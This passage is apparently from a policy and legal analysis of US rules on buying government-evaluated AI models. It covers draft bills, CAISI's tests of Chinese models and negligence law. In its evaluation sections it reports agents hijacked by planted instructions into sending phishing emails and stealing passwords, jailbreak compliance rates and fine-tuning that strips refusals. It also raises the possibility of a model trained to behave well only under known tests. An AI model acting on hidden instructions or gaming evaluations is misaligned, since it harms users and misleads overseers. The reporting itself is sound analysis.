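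Buyers would learn more than they do now. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. A hospital could see whether the verifier had found a material weakness and what it had told the developer to fix. The hospital couldn't get the redacted parts from the Commerce Department through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts them.

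If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. The largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, so their deadline could easily fall in the second half of 2028.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would not prohibit buying from a developer that failed its assessment. Section 8, on emergencies, is the part most likely to affect others besides developers. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time.

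Such an order would also bind anyone else who knows of it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. In the clinics agency's supply chain, the cloud host makes the developer's model available to Birch, and Birch makes it available to the agency inside its summarising tool. The order could therefore bind both once they knew of it. The agency's doctors only use the tool, so the order probably would not bind them, but they would still lose the tool. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

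So some companies that buy models to build products from them could break this law by continuing to supply a model after the government had declared it dangerous. Supplying a model that nobody had evaluated would remain lawful.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might cite this to challenge a purchasing rule that favoured evaluated models, arguing that the rule is a disguised restriction. The argument looks weak, because an agency that prefers a tested product is normally being cautious and has not found that a catastrophe is imminent.

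The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action by early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing in late August for a committee session in September and wanted to add language on containing models. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

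### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it to. A bill by Obernolte would give it a statutory basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, compared with the maximum of $10 million Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed.

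Putting the office into statute would not require anyone to use it. Several bills that the committee approved on the same day expressly create voluntary programmes, including one for documenting AI models and another for tracking their flaws. The first title of the Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also begins with the word "voluntary".

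The CAISI bill could still affect buyers indirectly. Tillipman's plan for a public testing method and accredited assessors depends on CAISI having money and statutory backing, and most of the older purchasing schemes that lasted were written into law by Congress. A statute would also make it less risky for an agency to base a purchasing condition on CAISI, because the next commerce secretary couldn't close the office with a memo.

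### Defence bills

Congress has already placed a testing duty on one buyer, the Pentagon. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires it to assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the section as applying mainly to the government. Another part of the act has intelligence agencies track and test the AI they use, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill.

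These duties resemble the White House's instruction that civilian agencies test high-impact systems. The buyer examines what it has bought or is about to use, and the law doesn't limit the buyer to models that CAISI or the NSA has already examined.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, were promoting a bill to make the Pentagon's AI suppliers disclose far more. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue rules requiring these companies to report who can access their model weights, any sabotage or theft, and "concerning" model behaviour, such as evading safeguards or acting unprompted. The companies would have to report a national security incident within 72 hours and a material vulnerability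 within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The $100 million threshold would probably cover the leading developers that sell to the Pentagon directly, since the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. It would not cover a small integrator like Birch. The bill would make the Pentagon a much better-informed customer, but the department could still buy a model that no public laboratory had tested.

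The defence bill is the most likely vehicle for any of these ideas, because Congress passes one every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. The only heading that mentions AI in that text's title on research and testing is for section 234, a pilot programme for tools that automatically check how well AI systems' data are protected. A trial of such tools would not oblige the Pentagon to buy evaluated models.

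Earlier drafts of the 2027 bill favoured speed. A House Armed Services subcommittee text included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. The House version would also have limited which defence contract clauses apply to commercial products (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Such a limit would make it even harder for a contracting officer to add a clause requiring an evaluation.

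### Pre-emption of state laws

Federal pre-emption, in which an act of Congress overrides state law, could decide whether states regulate developers or buyers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

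The bill spares state rules on organisations that use AI, as long as those rules place no substantive duty on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It also spares state rules on the government's own purchasing, without that condition. A state that lost its power to make developers accept an audit could therefore still tell its own agencies to buy only audited models. It might also try to impose the same rule on private hospitals. Developers would object, with some justification, that this amounted to a duty to undergo evaluation, because a hospital can't comply unless a developer cooperates. A state would be safer setting conditions only on its own purchases, so pre-emption meant to protect developers could lead states to do that.

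An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of subjects but has no expiry date.

Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left pre-emption out of the fiscal 2026 defence bill despite President Trump's support for it, after the Senate had kept it out of a tax bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the technology industry lost the fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. By November Congress was weighing a federal minimum that states could exceed.

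The November elections changed the prospects for all these bills. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to hurry two AI safety bills through (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

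A simple Democratic majority cannot enact laws that the president opposes. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, whose administration favours light regulation, could veto new AI laws. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A new federal standard would probably regulate developers first, as nearly every serious proposal has so far.

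### How a supervisor creates an expectation without a rule

Some buyers, most clearly banks, have a supervisor, an authority that inspects them regularly and can take action against them. American law requires banks to operate safely and soundly, and the federal banking agencies publish non-binding guidance on what careful banks do. Under a rule the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners may not criticise a bank for departing from that guidance. They can still criticise an unsafe practice, however, and a bank that has followed the guidance finds it much easier to show that its practice is safe.

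Guidance on model risk from 2011 shows how strong this effect can be. It called for people independent of the builders to check the statistical models that banks use to price loans or spot fraud. The same principle applied to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor kept the workings secret. Large banks set up model-validation departments, although no statute required them to.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance with a new version, which is aimed mainly at larger banks and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The best-known supervisory text on models therefore creates no expectation about the models that CAISI tests. The agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party suppliers is broad enough to cover those models. In it, the agencies ask banks to investigate a supplier in proportion to the risk, and they mention independent certifications against recognised standards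 as one kind of evidence.

Bank examiners could gradually make evaluations a de facto requirement without any agency writing a rule. Suppose a regional bank buys an AI assistant for its fraud investigators, and an examiner asks how the bank knows that a criminal can't hijack it with hidden instructions in an email. The bank has only the vendor's brochure. The examiner records a concern about weak checks on suppliers, and the bank spends months answering it. Next time, the bank chooses a model with a government evaluation, because an evaluation is easy to keep on file. Its consultants give other banks the same advice, and vendors start to mention evaluations in their sales material. After a few years, buying an unevaluated model might mean a long argument with an examiner, which few compliance officers would want.

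This seems unlikely to happen soon. A bank can rarely see what an evaluation found, so a competent examiner should give it little weight. In October 2025, two of the three agencies also proposed limiting examiners' formal criticisms largely to material financial risks, which would leave less room for informal pressure. Under the supplier guidance, a bank should check whether a product suits its own use, and the best way to do that is to test the assistant on its own emails.

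Hospitals are supervised in a similar but weaker way. Many qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body. In September 2025 the Commission and an industry coalition issued voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to assess and monitor the AI tools they use. If the Commission's inspectors began to ask for evidence of these checks, the hospital with the summarising tool would have a strong reason to produce it. But that evidence would show how well the tool works on the hospital's own wards, which CAISI does not test.

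### Rules that rely on a secret standard

If a federal regulator issued a binding rule that hospitals use only models below the NSA's classified cyber threshold, the Freedom of Information Act would be an obstacle. The Act requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, and an agency that fails to do so can't enforce the unpublished material against anyone who had no actual and timely notice of it.

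Agencies often incorporate a long technical standard into a rule by reference instead of printing it. The rule names the document, and the law treats the document as published. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the document must be "reasonably available" to the people affected. It can still cost money, as many private standards do, though people have long disputed how much access the public should have. The NSA's threshold, however, is not available to a hospital even for a fee.

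The procedure's second drawback for AI is that a rule can incorporate only the edition the Director approved, so the agency must amend the rule whenever the standard changes. Congress provided for automatic updates to the toy standard, but an ordinary regulator has no power to do this, so its rule would soon fall behind a cyber benchmark, even a public one.

One reply from defenders of a secret threshold is that the rule could refer to a public list of models and leave out the standard. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of telecoms equipment that national security agencies consider too risky, and companies may not spend certain federal subsidies on anything on the list. A small telephone company can obey by looking up the equipment, without knowing the agencies' reasons. A hospital could check a list of models just as easily, if the NSA published its designations.

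A list solves the hospital's problem, but a developer that loses its customers will want to know why, and the courts may give it part of an answer. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company forced by presidential order to give up its wind-farm projects near a naval site should have received the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply. The court did not order the government to hand over classified material. Dogwood's developer might therefore learn the general case against its model without ever seeing the score.

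Another reply, which Tillipman proposes, is a public standard with a classified annex. The public part would list what a developer had to submit, the kinds of ability evaluators would measure and the safeguards the developer needed. The government already does something like this for equipment that must not leak secrets through stray electrical signals. The detailed limits are classified. Manufacturers with security clearances build and test equipment to meet them, and officials choose from a list of certified products.

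Whether such a standard would be fair depends on what the annex contains. If a developer could predict fairly well from the public part whether its model would pass, the annex would be keeping only the test questions secret. If the annex contained the pass mark, the public part would be little more than instructions for applying, and the original objection would return.

The Pentagon could avoid most of these difficulties by showing the threshold to contractors with clearances, who would then have actual notice of it. That might work for a few large suppliers of classified systems, but not for thousands of hospitals. Congress could also set aside the publication rules by statute, but constitutional due process would still apply, and courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule they could not read.

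## What counts as an unevaluated model

A workable definition of an unevaluated model is a model, or a version of one, for which the buyer knows of no government evaluation. The definition depends on the buyer's knowledge because CAISI doesn't publish a list of the models it has tested. Some definition would be needed before a rule, contract or court could penalise the use of an unevaluated model.

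### Five conditions a buyer may face

Most models have never had a government evaluation, usually because no evaluator had a reason to look at them. The lack of one therefore does not count against a model. The buyer has to rely on its own tests, which it should run anyway to find out whether the product does the job.

A government may also have evaluated a model without publishing the result, as with most leading American models. A private buyer can hardly tell such a model from an unevaluated one, so it should ask the developer in writing which version the government tested, when, and what the developer changed afterwards. If the developer won't answer, the buyer is no better off than with an untested model.

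If the evaluators tested another version, the buyer needs to find out what has changed since and which findings still apply.

A model with adverse findings still counts as evaluated, and the buyer may know more about it than about any rival. The buyer should ask whether the weaknesses found matter for the task. A model that attackers can easily hijack is a bad choice for a tool that reads emails from strangers, but it may be acceptable for one that only proofreads the company's own brochures.

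Finally, a law or order may prohibit the model. The buyer then has to check whether the ban applies to them. If it does, a good test result won't exempt them.

If a purchasing form's only question were "Has a government evaluated this model?", the answer would be yes for DeepSeek's R1, which did badly in government tests and which civilian federal agencies may not buy, and no for a harmless document sorter.

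### Copies, tools, updates and small models

A fine-tuned copy is a model that someone has trained on additional examples, often to suit one company's work. Findings about the original's general ability will often still roughly hold for the copy, but findings about its safeguards may not. In November 2026 two House committee chairs reported that a Chinese model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent after an estimated $4,400 of work intended to reduce its safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning should do less damage, but a buyer can't assume it does none, so a fine-tuned copy should be classed with models that were evaluated in another version.

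The buyer also has to know that the model is a copy. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. CAISI had evaluated a Moonshot model in 2025, but a Cursor customer would have had no reason to look up that evaluation.

An evaluated model with new tools has the same weights but can do different things. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit when it worked as an agent. CAISI attributed the difference partly to framing, because the exploit tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. Whatever the cause, results from a chat window are a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent. CAISI's hijacking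 test gives the model simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, so its results are useful to someone buying an office assistant but much less useful to someone buying a tool that approves payments.

When a vendor updates an evaluated model without telling the buyer, the buyer is using an unevaluated model without knowing it. Buyers can catch some of these updates by asking the model the same test questions every week and comparing the answers. A fair rule would not punish a buyer for a change that nobody told it about and that it could not reasonably have noticed.

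An open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers doesn't have this problem. CAISI's published tests are also closest to this kind of use. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and added no safeguards, as a self-hosting company might. It warned that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

A model's scores still depend on the settings used to test it. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its own users. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in that assessment but 24 per cent in the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 later the same month. The gap is small, but under a rule with a pass mark of 22 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have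 failed on the first score and passed on the second.

People who test for cyberattacks will probably never test a small model that sorts invoices. The model is unevaluated by any definition, so a rule against buying unevaluated models would exclude it, even though it is among the models least able to do the harm evaluators look for. The rule would therefore need to exempt models below some limit, such as the computing threshold in California's SB 53.

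### CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models

The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, which partly explains why CAISI's public evaluations focus so heavily on Chinese models.

| Model, and date of publication | Main comparison models | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks |
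| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Solved 56 per cent of a set of real software problems, against 63 for GPT-5 and 67 for Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21 per cent on ExploitBench, against 57, 38 and 41 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American models as a group; GLM-5.2 | Reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 and 11 |

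CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 19 benchmarks, and the security results were the most damaging. CAISI gave the models tasks as agents and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

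CAISI also measures how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. An American company using the model for English customer emails could reasonably care much less about this result than a newspaper translating Chinese sources.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best argument for having a public tester. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks in advance, some of them private, and on these the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the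 time.

Some of the early weaknesses have shrunk. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who rejected GLM-5.2 because of the 2025 findings on DeepSeek would be judging it by an older model from a different company.

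Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leaders. According to NIST, it could not run arbitrary code by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models did so with 20 on average. The evaluators published their results on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights, so a company that downloads the weights later should check that they match the version tested.

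CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. The House chairs presumably mean this model when they write that NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

### How the findings became arguments for bans

In CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, three of the company's models were easy to hijack and jailbreak. When CAISI released it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the evaluation doesn't support a claim that broad. It didn't test French or Canadian models, and the later results for GLM-5.2 suggest that poor resistance to hijacking isn't a fixed trait of Chinese models.

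A better argument for a ban is that a government may not want a company that answers to the Chinese government to shape the software its officials use, however well the software scores on tests. Evaluators can't do much to resolve this concern, because a developer could in principle train a model to behave well in every test they know how to run.

The main federal ban applies to a named company, DeepSeek. Under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek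 products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

Homeland Security's ban names DeepSeek as a company, so it covers DeepSeek's new model whether or not anyone has evaluated it. DeepSeek released that model only days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). The model is very unlikely to have prompted the order, which was originally released on 24 July.

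Congress separately required the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. These measures apply only to public bodies and, in some cases, their contractors, so a private hospital in Texas can still run a DeepSeek model. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Zhipu, restricts what Americans may export to listed companies but does not in itself forbid them to use a model they have downloaded.

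### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They want to bar these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work.

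The chairs examined three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. An assistant built on one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving.

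The chairs also say that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since engineers often download a model only to try it. But payments would be a worse measure, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing.

#### How long removal would take

The report's foreword compares these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to set aside $5 billion to replace. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) relays the warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. However, the foreword itself estimates that replacing a model "can take months of work".

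The evidence from DoorDash supports the shorter estimate. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, according to the company, one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment. Removal across the whole economy could still take years, because companies rename and adapt models and pass them on inside other products. Many buyers therefore wouldn't know they had anything to remove.

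The chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help buyers regardless of their views on China, because a Cursor customer could see that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model and look for an evaluation of that model. The administration has considered a cruder form of disclosure. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

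The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. If Congress adopted both proposals, the evaluations would matter mainly to private buyers, since a federal contractor would normally have to avoid the models however well they scored.

#### The case for using the models

Companies choose these models for commercial reasons. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairs recognised that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). According to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the investigation began partly because Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

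CAISI's own figures partly support the argument about cost. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. American open-weight models aren't an easy substitute. The best of them came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees looked at.

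A company that has the weights on its own servers can also train the model on its own cases, withhold customers' data from the developer and keep using the same version if the developer changes its terms. The chairs accept that hosting in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data straight to China. They worry more about dependence, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

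Defenders of open models also value being able to inspect them. Both companies and CAISI can run any test they like on an open-weight model, as often as they like. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The chairs cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company would miss this if its tests never mentioned those topics. Open weights therefore allow a thorough examination, which most buyers of closed models don't get, but testers still have to think of the right tests.

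In their most alarming example, the chairs report that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not stop such an attack, because the attacker could still download the model.

### An illustration: one federal customer and fifty private ones

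Elm, a fictional software firm, sells a tool that drafts replies to customer emails. It runs an open-weight model on its own servers and has 51 customers, one of them a civilian federal agency. The table covers the case where Elm's contracts don't specifically require an evaluated model.

| Condition of Elm's model | Replace | Disclose | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never evaluated | Nothing | Whatever documents the agency's contract calls for | The model for all 51 customers, and Elm's own test results |
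| Evaluated, no published result | Nothing | The fact of the test, if Elm can prove it, without implying that the model passed | The developer's written statement of the version and date |
| Evaluated in another version | Nothing | That Elm changed the model, in any claim that mentions the evaluation | The original file, a record of the changes and fresh tests |
| Evaluated with adverse findings | The model, if the weakness affects the tool and Elm can't fix it | The finding, if a contract requires it or a customer asks | Evidence that any fix works |
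| Prohibited for civilian agencies | The model in the agency's version | To the agency, that the tool contains it | The model for the fifty private customers, if they want it |

If the contract includes GSA's AI clause, Elm's duties to the agency also depend on that clause, whose foreign-control terms can affect an open-weight model even if no order has banned it. In the row on adverse findings, a weakness to hijacking would be serious because Elm's tool reads emails from strangers. Whether Elm would be negligent to keep using such a model is a separate question.

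If Elm's model comes from DeepSeek, Elm has to change only the agency's version, but changing every customer's version may be cheaper. Suppose each customer pays $100,000 a year. Adapting the tool to an American model costs $60,000 once, maintaining a second version costs $40,000 a year, and running the new model costs an extra $2,000 a year per customer.

Running two versions would add $42,000 a year to Elm's costs, and moving everyone to the American model would add $102,000, so Elm would keep DeepSeek for its private customers. Over a three-year contract, the second version would cost $186,000 including the adaptation, and the agency would pay $300,000 in fees, so the agency is probably still worth serving.

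But if the American model costs less than $800 a year more to run for each customer, the extra cost for the fifty private customers is less than the $40,000 that Elm would spend on a second version. Elm would then move all 51 customers to the American model, so an order addressed to federal agencies would also remove DeepSeek from fifty private companies that were free to keep it.

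## Liability for harm and for false statements

A person injured by an AI tool can sue the organisation that used it, even if the organisation broke no law by choosing an unevaluated model. If judges and juries treated the lack of a government evaluation as careless, buyers would need one almost as much as if a statute required it. No court is known to have done so, and the ordinary rules of negligence make it unlikely for most uses of AI. A supplier faces a more immediate risk of liability if it falsely tells a federal agency that the government has evaluated its model.

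### What an injured patient has to prove

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that it breached the duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Suppose the hospital's summarising tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor relying on the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies. The hospital plainly owed the patient a duty of care, and the injury counts as damage. The dispute would be over breach and causation, so the patient's lawyer would have to use the missing evaluation to prove one or both.

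Courts defer to doctors more than to most defendants. What competent doctors customarily do generally sets their standard of care, as Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains, and English courts apply a similar rule, the *Bolam* test. A hospital's choice of software may not get the same deference, because purchasing is not really a medical skill.

### How courts treat custom, statutes and standards

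In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the American east coast when a gale came up. Each tug lost its last barge off New Jersey. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but the two captains missed them because their own radios were out of order. Four other tows had taken shelter, and those of their captains who testified had heard that morning's forecast or something like it. The tugs' owner could point out that only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

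In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A hospital therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that no other hospital asks about evaluations. But Hand did not make every new device compulsory, and he stressed that a radio was cheap and fairly reliable and that the crews had no other way to learn of the danger.

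Breaking a statute is more serious. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a summary of case law that many courts follow, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. No statute currently requires a hospital to use an evaluated model, so the doctrine doesn't help the patient. Even if Congress passed such a law to prevent cyberattacks, the doctrine wouldn't apply to a missed allergy, because the law wouldn't aim to prevent that type of accident. The *Restatement* also excuses a defendant that neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply, which could protect a hospital whose vendor had swapped the model without telling it.

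The New York case *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) is a close parallel to the use of an unevaluated model. A patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence, and the trial judge told the jury that it could infer negligence from the missing licence. The appeal court disagreed, because an unlicensed person can still treat a patient competently, and required her to show that the treatment itself was careless. By the same reasoning, an unevaluated model can still summarise records well.

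Voluntary standards have less force than statutes. A company that departs from a voluntary standard isn't automatically negligent, but the injured person may offer the departure as evidence, according to Crowell & Moring. Following a standard is evidence of care, but in suits against product suppliers, New Mexico judges instruct juries that it "is not conclusive" (NMOneSource, *Ordinary care; evidence*). The instruction also covers government standards.

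*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how American courts have used standards in technology cases. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply was rarely enough by itself to settle one. The sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases, but the pattern held for products as different as ladders, cars and medical devices. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards. Custom persuades judges because it reflects years of experience with accidents, and organisations are writing AI standards before that experience exists.

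In the cases reviewed, judges often asked whether a standard applied to the particular defendant and risk. For example, a manufacturer may object that a workplace safety rule was written for employers. A hospital could similarly object that CAISI designed its tests for developers and national security agencies.

The main exceptions come from legislation. Under a law passed by Congress, federal approval of some high-risk medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their safety. An evaluation by CAISI has no such effect, because it isn't an approval and no statute gives it any weight in court.

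### Whether an evaluation would have prevented the injury

In *The T.J. Hooper* the tugs could have had radios, the forecasts covered the danger, and a captain who heard them would have taken shelter. The captain of the *Montrose* said in evidence that he would have. To blame the hospital for using an unevaluated model, the patient would need an equally complete argument:

- The hospital could have obtained an evaluated model, or an evaluation of its own model, at a reasonable cost.
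- The evaluation would have tested for the failure that injured the patient.
- The hospital would have seen the result and chosen a different model, and the different model would have included the allergy.

#### Was an evaluation available?

A hospital can't order a test from CAISI the way a tug owner could buy a radio in a shop. It could choose a model from a developer with a CAISI agreement, but it may struggle to find out whether CAISI tested the version on sale. This premise is therefore partly true for the leading American models and mostly false for a small supplier such as Dogwood.

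The hospital could easily have tested the tool itself by giving it several hundred old records and having nurses check the summaries, and the patient's lawyer would do much better to ask why it didn't.

#### Would it have tested the relevant risk?

A cyber test would almost certainly not reveal how likely a model is to miss a patient's allergy. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model completes 28 steps of a simulated 32-step network attack and leaves out 3 per cent of allergies, while another completes 5 steps and leaves out 1 per cent. The first model is much better at hacking and three times as likely to harm the patient, but the test would reveal only the difference in hacking.

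Models that are good at difficult computer tasks tend to be more capable in general, so a high cyber score is weak evidence that a model reads carefully. But it is a poor basis for choosing a model for work that depends on careful reading.

The premise that an evaluation could have warned the hospital is much stronger if the injury is a leak of patients' records, caused by a tool following instructions that an attacker hid in a referral letter. CAISI has tested models for this weakness.

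#### Would the result have changed the choice?

An evaluation can't change what the hospital buys if the hospital never sees the result, and CAISI has published little about American models. So the patient would have to argue that the developer would have fixed the fault or withdrawn the model after seeing the findings. That argument is speculative when the evaluators weren't looking for the fault.

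A buyer is in a much worse position if the government has published a bad result, as CAISI did in 2025 when it found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack. If an attacker hijacked the email tool sold by Elm, the fictional software firm, Elm would struggle to explain why it kept using one of those models without extra protection, because the danger was public, it was the same danger that caused the harm, and better models were on sale. Of the five conditions a model can be in, adverse findings are the most useful to an injured person's lawyer, except perhaps for an outright ban, and having no evaluation is among the least useful.

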